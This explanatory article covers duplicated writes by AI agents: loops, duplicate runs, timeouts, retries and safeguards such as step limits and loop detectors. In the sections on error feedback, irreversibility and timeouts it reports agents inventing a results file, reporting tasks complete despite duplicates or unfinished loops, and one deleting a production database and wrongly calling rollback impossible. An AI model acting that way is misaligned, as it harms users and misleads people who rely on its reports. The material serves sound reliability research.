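# Loops, duplicate runs and dry runs in AI agents that change external systems

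## What is a write-capable agent, and why can repeating an action do harm?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool and reading the result. Some agents only look things up and answer questions. A write-capable agent can also change systems outside itself, for example by charging a card, sending an email, editing a customer's record or putting a new version of a program into service. Each such change is called a write. A write can do harm if it happens again when nobody asked for the repeat.

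For example, a firm might instruct its agent to charge three customers $40 each, email each of them a receipt, and open one ticket (an entry in the firm's list of work items) so that a bookkeeper can check the month's billing. One pass through this task makes seven writes (three charges, three emails and one ticket) and brings in $120. The damage done by a second pass, and how much of it anyone can repair, vary from write to write.

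### From model to service and back

Every write passes through four parts. The model reads the task history and produces the next action as text, for instance a call to a "create charge" tool with a customer and an amount. It has no direct connection to the payment company. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool based on that text. It also keeps the history and controls when the agent stops. The tool turns the call into a request and sends it over a network. A service, here the payment company's computers, carries out the request and sends back an answer. The harness adds the answer to the history, the model reads it, and the cycle repeats. At one call per turn, the billing task takes at least seven turns, and more if the agent looks up the customers first.

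The simplest harness that Li (2026) used to study duplicated writes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* gives the model fixed instructions, the task and a list of tools, and allows up to 40 tool calls. If the model answers without calling a tool, the harness prompts it to continue or finish, and after three such answers it ends the run. The number of actions an agent takes therefore depends partly on the harness, which contains no model. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and concluded more broadly that many failures that look like the model's own begin elsewhere in the system. That review covers agents that write software, but a billing agent has the same parts.

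Many tools connect to their services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tool calls. Its July release notes reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, though this doesn't measure how many agents are in use (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the July version, no session links one request to the next, so the connection alone doesn't show whether a second request for $40 repeats the first or is a new order. The same version lets a tool ask the user for confirmation during a call. The server replies that it needs input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before a query that would delete data.

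### Writes that bear repetition and writes that do not

A read retrieves information from a service without changing the service. An agent that lists a customer's charges ten times wastes time and model fees, but it doesn't change what the customer owes. Reads are also the main way an agent finds out what its writes have done.

Among writes, the first thing to ask is whether the write is idempotent, which means that it leaves the same state whether a service carries it out once or several times. Jena and Dalal (2023), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard that has since expired, define the term in this way, and the definition fits in one line of mathematics. If *s* is the state of the service and *f* is the write, then *f* is idempotent when *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). Three writes show the difference:

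- Setting a ticket to "closed" is idempotent. Whatever the status was before, it is "closed" after the first write and "closed" after the second.
- Adding a $40 charge is not. A customer's total of *b* dollars becomes *b* + 40 and then *b* + 80, unless the request carries an idempotency key, a label by which the service recognises a repeat.
- Sending an email is not idempotent either. One message in the inbox becomes two.

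As a rule of thumb, repeating a write is safe if it specifies the end result, but not if it adds something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the web's own standard, makes much the same distinction between PUT and POST requests. A PUT request replaces the state of an item with the one enclosed. A POST request hands data to the service to process by its own rules, often by creating a new item or appending to an old one. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, adds that a client unsure whether an idempotent request arrived can safely send it again.

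Even an idempotent action is not always safe to repeat, for two reasons. First, idempotence covers only the intended effect, and the action may have others. Fielding gives the example of an article with a version history, where replacing the current text may also add an entry to the history, so repeating the replacement could leave the text right but the history with an extra entry. Second, someone else may change the system before the repeat arrives. If the agent closes a ticket, a colleague reopens it, and a delayed copy of the agent's request then arrives, the ticket closes again, overriding the colleague's decision. The ticket service in Li's study guards against this by letting the caller state which status it expects and making the change only if the ticket still has that status.

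### Whether anyone can undo it

Whether an action is safe to repeat and whether it can be undone are separate questions, though people easily confuse them. Repeating a charge takes the customer's money twice, but a refund returns it. Deleting a user account is safe to repeat because the account is already gone, but the first deletion may have permanently destroyed something.

| | A repeat changes nothing further | A repeat adds another effect |
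|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo the write | Setting a ticket to "closed" (reopen it) | Charging $40 (refund it) |
| Nobody can undo the write | Deleting an account that has no backup | Sending an email |

MCP servers can describe their tools with labels called annotations. A March post on these annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists separate hints for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether it is idempotent, meaning that a client can safely call it again with the same arguments. By default, the standard treats an unlabelled tool as one that writes, may destroy something and is not safe to repeat. Nuxt's documentation page *Annotations & input examples* marks a sample tool for deleting users as both destructive and idempotent. Nothing enforces these hints, so a badly or dishonestly built server can label a tool that deletes data as read-only.

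No hint indicates whether a write can be undone, and "destructive" is a poor substitute. The Model Context Protocol's C# documentation contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones. By that wording, an email is additive because it adds a message and overwrites nothing. But a sent email cannot be recalled, and the mail tool's description in Li's study includes this warning. A harness that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls could send every email without asking.

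Whether an action can be undone often depends on what somebody set up beforehand. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly writes that a deleted server full of customer data may be recoverable if a snapshot or backup exists and is probably lost if none does, whereas no preparation can undo an email that has been read. He recommends going through an agent's possible actions in advance and checking whether each damaging one can be undone. The agent itself may misjudge this. Vanlightly describes a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's production database and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

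### How an action comes to happen more than once

Repeated actions can reach a service in different ways, which call for different remedies. Jarmak's monograph usefully distinguishes between a piece of work, the attempts at it, and the effects those attempts have on outside systems.

In a loop, an agent repeats a step within a single attempt at a task. It sends the first customer's receipt, does not register that this step is finished, and sends it again, perhaps many times. Several agents can also form a loop. If one opens a ticket whenever an email arrives and another sends an email whenever a ticket opens, they can keep triggering each other without bringing the task closer to completion.

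A single instruction can also take effect twice, even when the agent isn't stuck in a loop. For example, the agent requests one charge and the payment company makes it, but the confirmation gets lost on its way back, so the model or some layer of software beneath it sends the request again. In other cases, the network delivers one request twice and no error appears.

A duplicate run is a second attempt at work that another run has done or is still doing. For example, a scheduler might start the month's billing twice, or an employee might restart it because the first run seemed stuck. Each run makes its seven writes correctly, so a reviewer who checked only one run would find nothing wrong.

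The distinction matters because a safeguard may stop only one kind of repetition. For example, a limit of seven writes per run halts a loop after the seventh write. It does not stop a duplicate run, because neither run exceeds the limit, or a request that the network delivers twice, because the harness counts it only once.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Engineers use three terms to describe what a system guarantees about a write. At-most-once means the write takes effect once or not at all. At-least-once means it takes effect one or more times. Exactly-once combines both guarantees, so no required write is missed or repeated.

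For example, suppose the agent has charged two customers and its request to charge a third times out. According to Jena and Dalal, a client in that position does not know whether the service made the change, whether the failure affected the request or the response, or whether it is safe to try again. This is an ambiguous outcome, and neither blanket rule handles it well.

An agent that resends a charge until it gets an answer will eventually get the charge through, but may charge the customer twice. An agent that never resends can't cause a second charge by retrying, but the first may never have happened. Let *p* be the probability that the original charge took effect. Resending once then overcharges the customer by $40 × *p* on average, and giving up leaves the firm short by $40 × (1 − *p*) on average. At *p* = ½, the customer's average loss from resending equals the firm's average loss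 from giving up, at $20.

Giving up can lose more than money. An agent that abandons the run at the third charge also leaves the receipts unsent and the ticket unopened, so four further writes are missing and two customers have paid without getting a receipt by email. An agent that skips the doubtful charge and carries on may send the third customer a receipt for a payment that never took place. Stopping at the first error means accepting missing work, even if it seems cautious, and for a payroll or a security fix that may be worse than a duplicate. For money transfers, Jena and Dalal put avoiding duplicates first, and their draft states that services must not allow duplicate records of a transfer.

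Li's study scores agents using a program that keeps a ledger of every write that takes effect in a set of simulated services. For each required effect, the program counts how many times the effect occurred during the run, *x*, and how many instances remain at the end, *ℓ*. The task succeeds if every *ℓ* reaches the required number and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It is exactly-once successful if, in addition, no *x* exceeds the required number. The second test is stricter because duplicates count even if the agent later reverses them, as when it charges a customer twice and refunds one charge.

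### What one full repetition costs

Suppose all seven writes of the billing task happen twice. The customers pay $240 instead of $120 and receive three extra emails, and the bookkeeper finds a second ticket. Each further pass adds the same harm, so after *n* complete passes the excess charges come to $120 × (*n* − 1). Ten passes produce $1,080 in excess charges, 27 extra emails and nine extra tickets.

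Three refunds return the $120, and the bookkeeper can delete the second ticket or close it as a duplicate. The emails can't be unsent, and an apology would add another email. The refunds may not fully compensate every customer either, since one whose account ran out of money in the meantime may have paid a bank fee that the refund does not cover.

The repair here takes four more writes, which can also go wrong. An agent that refunds both of a customer's charges reverses the original as well as the duplicate, and Li's grader counts refunding the original as damage. A repeated refund is less of a worry, at least in Li's billing service, which rejects a second refund of the same charge. If all four repairs succeed, the firm holds the correct $120 and has one valid ticket. By Li's definitions, the task then succeeds but still fails the exactly-once test, because *x* = 2 for every charge, every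 email and the ticket.

Nobody can take the emails back, so a firm has reason to review an agent's writes before they happen. It can do this with a dry run, an execution that shows what the agent would write without letting any of the writes take effect.

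## How do agents get into loops, and what stops them?

An agent can get stuck in a loop only if there is a feedback path, a route by which the outcome of one step starts another until execution returns to where it began. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which such a path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. An agent that takes 200 steps under a working limit is not in an infinite loop by this definition. A three-step cycle is one if nothing guarantees that it will stop, even if it has always stopped so far.

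### Four feedback paths

Many harnesses need the model's reply in a fixed format and check it with a parser, a program that turns text into structured data. If the parser rejects the reply, the harness requests another. Hou and colleagues found a retry loop of this kind in the planner of an open project named LiteRAG, with no limit on attempts, time or the amount of text. The planner keeps requesting a plan from a model until a variable called "success" becomes true. If the parser fails, the code discards the error and repeats the request. If the parser succeeds but a later check rejects the plan, the code sets "success" back to false and the request also repeats. This loop wastes only model calls, but it would do more damage if it also changed an external system. If the billing agent emailed a receipt and the parser then kept rejecting the format of its report, a harness that repeated the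 whole step would send another receipt each time.

Agents can also get into loops by calling tools. In the project bisheng, the code keeps calling the model as long as each reply ends with a tool request. When the model asks for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history and sends the longer history back. The loop contains a "break" command, but this only exits an inner loop over the tool requests in one reply. The outer loop ends when the model stops asking for tools, and nothing forces the model to stop. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic-sequencing pipelines with an open model, needed a safeguard because the model tended to repeat a tool call when its work was already complete.

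Agents can also get into a loop with each other. If two agents are both instructed to answer every message they receive, each answer prompts another. The messages may all differ, so no single step looks like a repeat.

In the last kind of loop, an agent's own write triggers its next run. Amazon's documentation page *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* gives the example of a program that starts whenever a message enters a queue and then adds its own message to the same queue. An agent that starts whenever a ticket changes and finishes by commenting on it has the same fault. Each run is short and ends normally, so the log of any one run shows nothing wrong.

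### Results that leave the model unsure what to do

Agents repeat these paths partly because tool responses can be ambiguous. If a mail tool returns "request processed", it's unclear whether the email has been sent or is still waiting, so the model may send it again.

Error messages are also a problem, because errors that need different responses all reach the model in the same form, as the result of a tool call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes errors by what the agent should do next. A service that is temporarily unavailable may respond on a second try. A call that failed because a field was empty needs that field filled in. A call refused for lack of permission will be refused again however often the agent repeats it.

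Woo and colleagues tested the effect of clearer feedback by giving a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With the plain error, the agent made 7.7 requests on average with one model and 3.8 with a larger one. In a third of the smaller model's runs and half of the larger model's, it also wrote a file of results that it could only have invented. The researchers then added a note to tell the agent that retrying or changing the arguments would not help and that it should tell the user. In all 12 runs with this note, the agent made one request and reported the problem. The difference is large, although 12 runs is a small sample.

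The position of the note mattered as well as its wording. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling tools after a permanent error when the researchers had removed the failed call from its history. Even the sentence "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. A new user message placed after the failed exchange stopped it in 59 of 60. Other models had the opposite weakness. Five of the six in the first study retried a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response.

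Advice to retry is useful for reads but risky for writes. Woo and colleagues would limit it to calls that only read, calls known to be idempotent, and calls that another system protects against duplication. Their experiments used read-only and benchmark tools, so they did not measure duplicated writes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that an action may have taken effect despite a timeout error, which makes a timeout an especially poor reason to repeat a write.

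### History lost when the context is shortened

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When the history outgrows this window, many harnesses replace it with a summary or a selection, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives whatever compaction leaves out. Suppose the billing agent has made three charges and sent two receipts when its harness compacts the history to "charged customers, now sending receipts". The summary is true, but it doesn't record who already has a receipt. If the agent starts again from the first customer, it sends two duplicate receipts.

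Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured the effect of compaction on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway through, had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the same point with no more actions than the original run had needed. Across twelve summarising models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best model, Claude Opus 5. Among the failed runs, repetition of finished work was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary had a critical omission, and 13.8 points more common when it had lost track of progress. These are associations among failed runs with severely shortened histories, so they do not show how often ordinary compaction leads to repeated work.

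Other experiments also found more repetition after compaction. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested ways to shorten the model's internal record of what it has read. Under one method, the share of near-duplicate search queries rose from 11.7% to 21.3%, though the study used a small model and counted only reads. The effect seems to depend on the agent. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised the share of long repetitive runs from 11% to 23% in a group of agents that tended to stop early, but changed little in the strongest group.

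An agent can recover some of what a summary loses by checking the external system. In Chen and colleagues' software tasks, the files kept the changes made so far. Given the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, but no history, the agent solved 71.9% of the tasks. With the original files and the same few actions left, it solved 15.6%. A billing agent could likewise list existing charges before making another, and search the sent mail if its tools allow that. Some harnesses also try to prevent duplicate work through instructions. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompts used by the coding tool Codex CLI, which instruct the summarising model to include current progress and the model that takes over to avoid duplicating work. Such an instruction helps only if the summary lists each finished write.

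### Missing limits in published code

To find out how many real projects have feedback paths without a limit, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyzes source code without running any agent. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, growing histories and limits, then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which. It searches the graph for cycles that reach a costly call or a history that keeps growing, and checks whether a limit covers each cycle. A language model discards doubtful candidates, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest.

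They applied it to 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, a site where developers publish code. The graph search produced 340 candidates, the language model cut these to 74 findings, and the reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The confirmed cases fall into six patterns:

| What leads back to an earlier step | Findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
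| Agents conversing without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, but this is not the share of agents that loop. A project without a limit may never need one, and an agent with a generous limit can reach it every day without its project being counted. IAL-Scan also missed at least seven cases, which the researchers confirmed when they reviewed alerts from two other methods. They excluded runs in which an agent makes no progress for reasons that the code doesn't reveal, though they cite user reports of such loops in deployed agents.

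Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 cases could run up model fees, 65 could block the model service for others, 19 could fill the context window and five could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit. They name repeated outside effects among the dangers of loops, but their count has no category for duplicated charges or emails, and they did not measure harm to anyone's records. The study is therefore weak evidence of what loops do to the systems that agents change, though it is good evidence of how loops arise.

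### Loops provoked in running agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports loops observed in running agents. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, their own storage and the ability to run commands on a server. In one case study, someone other than the agents' owner tried four times to start a loop.

In the first attempt, an agent had to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It found one recent change, waited about three minutes, and stopped. In the second, each check changed the file being checked. The agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete, rather than repeating the check itself. In the third, two agents compared notes on their projects, and for about six minutes one mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's. In the fourth,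 both agents were told to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers measure model use. One agent also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The researchers set out to cause these loops, so the results show that ordinary-sounding requests can produce them, but not how often they do. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is fewer than 7,000 a day, which a spending alarm set to catch expensive runs could easily miss. The agents had also moved on to designing a protocol for coordinating their work, so a program that compared their messages would not have flagged them as repetition.

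### Limits on steps, time and money

The simplest remedy is a limit that software outside the model enforces. Popular agent frameworks let developers set one. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI offer similar settings. Hou and colleagues found that developers omit these settings, choose ineffective values or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

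A step limit ensures that a run ends, but the agent may do a lot of damage first. With a limit of 25 steps and one tool call per step, an agent in the billing task that makes its three charges and then gets stuck on the first receipt sends that customer 22 emails. It sends the other two customers none and never opens the ticket. If the model can request several tools in one reply, as bisheng's code allows, the total may be higher. At five emails per step, 25 steps allow 125 emails.

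Lowering the step limit helps only a little. The billing task needs seven writes, and an agent working properly may need more steps to look up customers or correct a mistake. Any limit high enough for this work also allows an agent to send surplus emails.

Time limits have the same weakness. An agent that sends one email every two seconds can send 300 within a ten-minute limit. A budget for model fees is a poor guide to harm because an email that embarrasses the firm costs no more to generate than a harmless one. Both limits are still worth having because they stop loops that write nothing to external systems but keep adding to model fees.

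### Limits on each kind of write

The step limit allows 25 emails, but the harness could also set a separate limit on each type of action. For the billing task, it could allow three charges, three emails and one ticket, and refuse anything further. All three emails could still go to the first customer, but a limit of one receipt per customer prevents that.

The harness or the tool should keep the count, because compaction may drop it if it exists only in the history that the model reads. The refusal also needs clear wording. An agent that receives only "error" may try the same email again. Woo and colleagues' results suggest that an agent is more likely to stop and tell the user if it is told plainly that no retry will help.

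The argument for limiting how often an agent can make each kind of write is mostly arithmetic. Hou and colleagues list turn limits, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as the usual bounds. Their closest example to a limit per kind of write is a project that allows two tool calls. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues tested such a limit. Somebody also has to know the right number in advance, which is easy for a month's billing with a fixed list of customers but hard for an agent that answers whatever mail arrives. A relative limit, such as one reply for each incoming message, may work better for the mail agent, though two agents that keep answering each other would both stay within it.

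### Why a bound must cover the path that repeats

A program can loop forever even if it contains a limit. Hou and colleagues describe an agent with a turn limit inside a larger cycle, in which an evaluator judges the agent's work and sends it back if it is unsatisfactory. The turn count restarts each time the work is sent back. If the limit is 25 turns and the evaluator rejects the work ten times, the agent may have taken 250 turns without exceeding its limit. The cycle is guaranteed to end only if the program also limits the number of rejections or sets a single budget for all the rounds.

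A limit on the agent's steps would not have stopped the two background programs in *Agents of Chaos*, because they continued after the agent's run had finished. A per-run limit also doesn't stop an agent that triggers itself through its own writes, since each run may make only a single write.

A developer should therefore first trace how execution returns to its starting point, then bound that whole route. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks supply default budgets and pass them along the entire path, including handovers from one agent to another. They also caution that not every visible exit is a bound. In bisheng, the loop has an exit, but it depends on the model's output, which may itself be faulty.

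### Detecting repeated calls

A harness can look for repeated steps instead of counting all steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes such a detector. For each tool call, the harness computes a short fingerprint from the tool's name and arguments, and it keeps the fingerprints of the latest 20 calls. When a fingerprint recurs too often, the harness issues a warning. If the same call appears again, the harness pauses and asks the user for approval. The developers added the detector after seeing agents repeatedly read a non-existent file, a loop that their iteration limits were too coarse to catch.

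The method catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. That is soon enough for a file read but less suitable for an email, since the customer may already have several copies. For irreversible writes, the pause should come at the first repeat. The method also misses loops in which the model rewords the receipt each time, because every call then has a different fingerprint. Comparing only the customer and the type of email would catch these. Cycles longer than 20 calls also escape detection, because the earlier fingerprint drops out of the window before it recurs.

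A detector can also prompt the model to stop without blocking anything. *RADAgent* does this with a "nudge", an instruction to summarise its work and finish. It used the nudge 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 of those cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached a fixed limit on calls, which shows why a nudge needs a hard limit as a backup. The developers also replayed the loop with two simulated models. The one built to respond to nudges stopped at the fourth turn, and the one built to ignore them ran to the limit. This replay confirms little more than that the software works as designed.

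### Counters along chains of events

When each run in a loop starts the next through an event, the harness of a single run can't detect the loop, so information about earlier runs has to travel with the event. AWS does this for Lambda, its service for running a customer's code when something happens, such as a message arriving in a queue. Lambda attaches a count to each event, and when the customer's code responds by writing to a supported service, the new event carries a higher count. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. The protection is on by default, and AWS (2026) announced in August that it had reached all commercial regions.

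A limit of 16 is sensible for keeping a bill down but high for emails, since a program that sends one on every run will have sent about 16 before Lambda stops it. The count also measures only the length of a chain, not its branching. If every run put two messages into the queue, and each message carried its own count, 16 generations would come to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 runs.

The counter works only if every step in the chain passes it on. Lambda can follow it through two messaging services, file storage and one type of event bus, if the customer's program uses a recent enough version of AWS's software library. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database. It would presumably also miss a loop between an email account and a ticket system from other companies, unless the tools were built to copy the count into each email and ticket. AWS's warning email may arrive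 up to 3.5 hours after Lambda stops a loop, although a monitoring figure changes immediately. According to an AWS blog post, Lambda doesn't count its own automatic retries as part of a chain, so the counter doesn't protect against those.

GitHub prevents a similar loop by checking who made the change. Developers can set up workflows, which are automated jobs that start when, for example, someone uploads new code. A workflow that uploads code could therefore keep restarting itself. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, events caused by a workflow using GITHUB_TOKEN, the standard credential GitHub supplies, don't start new workflows, with two exceptions. Explicit requests to start a workflow always work, and when a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the new runs wait for a person to approve them.

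GitHub's rule stops the loop before the first repetition, whereas Lambda allows about 16. But GitHub's rule also blocks chains that developers want, so GitHub lets them bypass it by using a personal credential or a separate app's credential. An agent that works with its owner's personal credential therefore gets no protection from the rule. The same principle would suit the pair of agents that turn emails into tickets and tickets into emails. If each ticket recorded whether an agent had opened it, the second agent could ignore tickets opened by agents, and the cycle would never start.

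### False alarms

Some repetition is useful. An agent that has deployed a new version of a program may need to check every minute whether it has started, making the same call with the same arguments each time. A fingerprint detector would flag this, which is called polling. The first attempt in *Agents of Chaos* was polling, and the agent sensibly ended it without help. Programs also fetch long lists one page at a time. If a program does this by sending itself an event for each next page, Lambda's loop detection treats it as a runaway loop after about 16 pages. AWS advises against such designs but lets customers switch off the protection for them.

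People can also see a loop where there isn't one. Shapira and colleagues began studying loops after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down. It later emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. A false alarm may also stop messages that didn't trigger it. When Lambda hands over several messages in one batch, it drops them all if any message's count exceeds 16.

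A repeated read doesn't change the service, so a harness can be lenient with it. For instance, it can allow the same read many times, with a pause between attempts and a deadline. It can also check whether the results are changing before it treats the reads as a loop. Writes justify a stricter rule, but an exact repeat may still be correct, since a second $40 charge may be for a new order. A harness that compares only the customer and the amount will block that charge. To allow it and still stop a true duplicate, the harness needs a record of which order each charge belongs to.

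## How can one instruction take effect twice?

Even if an agent never loops and correctly decides just once to charge a customer $40, the customer may still pay $80. This usually starts when the response to a request never arrives.

### One timeout, several possible outcomes

A timeout means only that the software that sent a request has stopped waiting for the reply. In the support thread *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a developer describes an agent that told its user its calendar actions had failed, although the events were in the calendar. The software had separate time limits for the network connection and the tool's answer, and setting the connection limit to 30 seconds didn't help.

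Li distinguishes five possible outcomes of a write: the service never carries it out, has already carried it out, has yet to carry it out, carries out only part of it, or carries it out twice. The agent sees only the response and whatever it reads back later. Li calls two outcomes observation-equivalent if the response is equally likely under both and every read gives the same result under both until the write becomes visible. A timeout can mean that the request was lost, that the write finished but its confirmation was lost, or that the write is still in progress. A general server error is no clearer, since the service may have made the change before it failed.

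Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that "unknown" describes the state of the software running the agent, not the state of the world. The charge has either happened or it hasn't, and the model can't tell which from the wording of the timeout. Li compared pairs of simulated runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 pairs. When Li ran the identical situation twice, the first action was the same in 82% of 272 pairs, so the agents were not detecting whether the write had taken effect.

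The agent could repeat the charge and risk a double payment, or assume the charge succeeded and risk a missing one. It could also issue a refund to be safe, but that may pay out money the firm never took. Waiting avoids all three mistakes but leaves the billing unfinished.

When databases share a transaction, the same doubt is temporary because they run a recovery procedure that resolves it. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an outside company's tool doesn't take part in such a procedure, so the doubt lasts until the tool offers some way to resolve it. The November 2025 version of MCP added an experimental feature for this, in which the tool returns a handle that the client can use to request the final status. If the reply containing the handle is lost, the agent faces the same doubt about the earlier request that should have returned it.

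### A check that works and a check that fails

The obvious precaution is a read-back, a query after the write to check whether it took effect. Suppose the billing agent sends the third customer's charge at 0 seconds and gets a timeout at 30 seconds. At 35 seconds it lists the customer's charges.

If the payment company made the charge at 2 seconds and only the confirmation got lost, the charge appears in the list. The agent moves on to the receipts, and the customer pays $40. Engineers call the missing confirmation a lost acknowledgement, and the read-back handles it completely.

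But the request may instead be sitting in a queue inside the payment company. The list at 35 seconds then correctly shows no charge yet. The agent charges again at 40 seconds and gets a confirmation. At 90 seconds the first request also takes effect, which is called a late commit, and the customer has now paid $80. Even if the agent had done a second read-back at 45 seconds, it would have seen exactly one charge and reported that all was well.

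| What happened to the first charge | List at 35 s | Charges in the end if the agent repeats at 40 s | Charges in the end if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service never carries it out | Empty | 1 | 0 |
| It took effect at 2 s, confirmation lost | Shows the charge | 2 | 1 |
| It took effect at 2 s, but the list updates late | Empty | 2 | 1 |
| It takes effect at 90 s | Empty | 2 | 1 |

An empty list therefore fits three situations, and repeating the charge is right in only one of them. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses these three situations to score agents' decisions. Under its rule, a retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if a valid idempotency key protects the repeat. An empty list doesn't provide that proof, so the rule counts a retry based on it alone as unsupported, even if no duplicate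 charge results.

One of the runs Li prints follows the late-commit pattern closely. In a simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its post timed out. It listed the recent posts, published a second time, listed the posts again, and later reported the task as completed. The post that had timed out went up at 90 seconds.

A list that updates late is easier to deal with, provided the service documents the delay. In Li's mail service, a sent message can take up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If a receipt went out at 2 seconds, a search at 35 seconds may miss it, but a search after 122 seconds will find it. However, the delay starts when the email goes out, and the agent doesn't know when that was. If the email goes out at 90 seconds, it may not appear until 210 seconds. An agent that gets an error at 30 seconds and waits two minutes will search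 at 150 seconds, when it may find nothing and send a second copy. Li saw agents make this mistake.

### Why checking alone cannot be enough

Li's first proposition, published in September, shows that an agent can't solve the problem by waiting longer unless it knows how long a request can remain in progress.

The proposition concerns a write that is not idempotent, accepts no idempotency key, and has just timed out. Li compares a world where the service never carries out the request with one where it does so *δ* seconds after the timeout. Suppose a recovery policy relies only on what the agent observes and always completes the task within *T* seconds in the first world. That policy is certain to produce a duplicate in the second world if *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the delay before a finished write shows up in reads.

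The proof starts with the first world, where no request is on its way, so the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again within *T* seconds. In the second world, the original request is still on its way, but up to that moment the agent has seen exactly what it saw in the first, one timeout followed by reads that show nothing. It has no basis for acting differently, so it sends the request again there too. The original request then also takes effect, and the task is carried out twice.

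In the billing example, the request times out at 30 seconds and the agent repeats it at 40, so *T* is about 10 seconds. The charge list has no delay, so *λ* is zero. The original request takes effect 60 seconds after the timeout, well over the 10 that the proposition requires. Even if the agent checked every minute and waited an hour before repeating the charge, a request delayed by two hours would still result in a second charge.

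Several assumptions carry this result, and each of them suggests a way out:

- The policy always finishes the job if the first request never executed. An agent that stops and reports its doubt escapes the proposition, but it leaves the charge unmade if the request was lost. In another of Li's LinkedIn runs with a late commit, GPT-6 Astra turned to the human operator instead of posting again, and only one post appeared.
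- Reads show finished writes and nothing else. A payment company that listed the request as "pending" would let the agent tell the two worlds apart.
- Nobody has told the agent how long a request can stay in progress. If the company guaranteed that no charge takes effect more than 60 seconds after the timeout, the agent could wait until then, allow for any delay in the list, read once and act on what it saw. According to Li, few services publish such a limit.
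- The service can't recognise a repeat. A key changes that.

The proposition shows that any policy of this kind fails if the delay is long enough, but not how often such delays occur. The 90 seconds are a setting in Li's simulation, and real payment companies may be much faster or, occasionally, much slower. Trofimov and Novikov argue for a similar limit on what software can guarantee when a tool offers no way to determine the outcome, but they leave the formal proof to later work.

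### Batches that stop halfway

Some tools make several writes in one call. Suppose the billing agent uses a tool that charges all three customers $40 each in one call, and the call times out after the second charge. Repeating the whole call charges the first two customers twice, so the firm collects $200 instead of $120. Treating the batch as finished leaves the firm $40 short. The agent needs a list of the individual charges to know that it should charge only the third customer.

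Li's simulation includes such a tool, which inserts database rows one at a time. If the request fails midway, the rows already inserted remain. A careful agent can recover fully because those rows are visible immediately, but it has to compare them with the whole task. A quick check that some charges exist would pass even though others are missing.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* notes that a service may also return the web's standard success code after applying only some of the changes. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent records an invoice, and the record may exist but lack required fields. The paper's remedy is to check every condition the finished task must meet, and somebody has to write down those conditions for each task.

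### A success that hides a second delivery

Unlike a timeout, redelivery gives the agent no sign that something may be wrong. The agent sends one charge request, the network delivers it twice, the payment company carries out both copies, and the agent receives an ordinary confirmation. It has no reason to check the list of charges, and if it did, it would find the second charge too late to prevent it.

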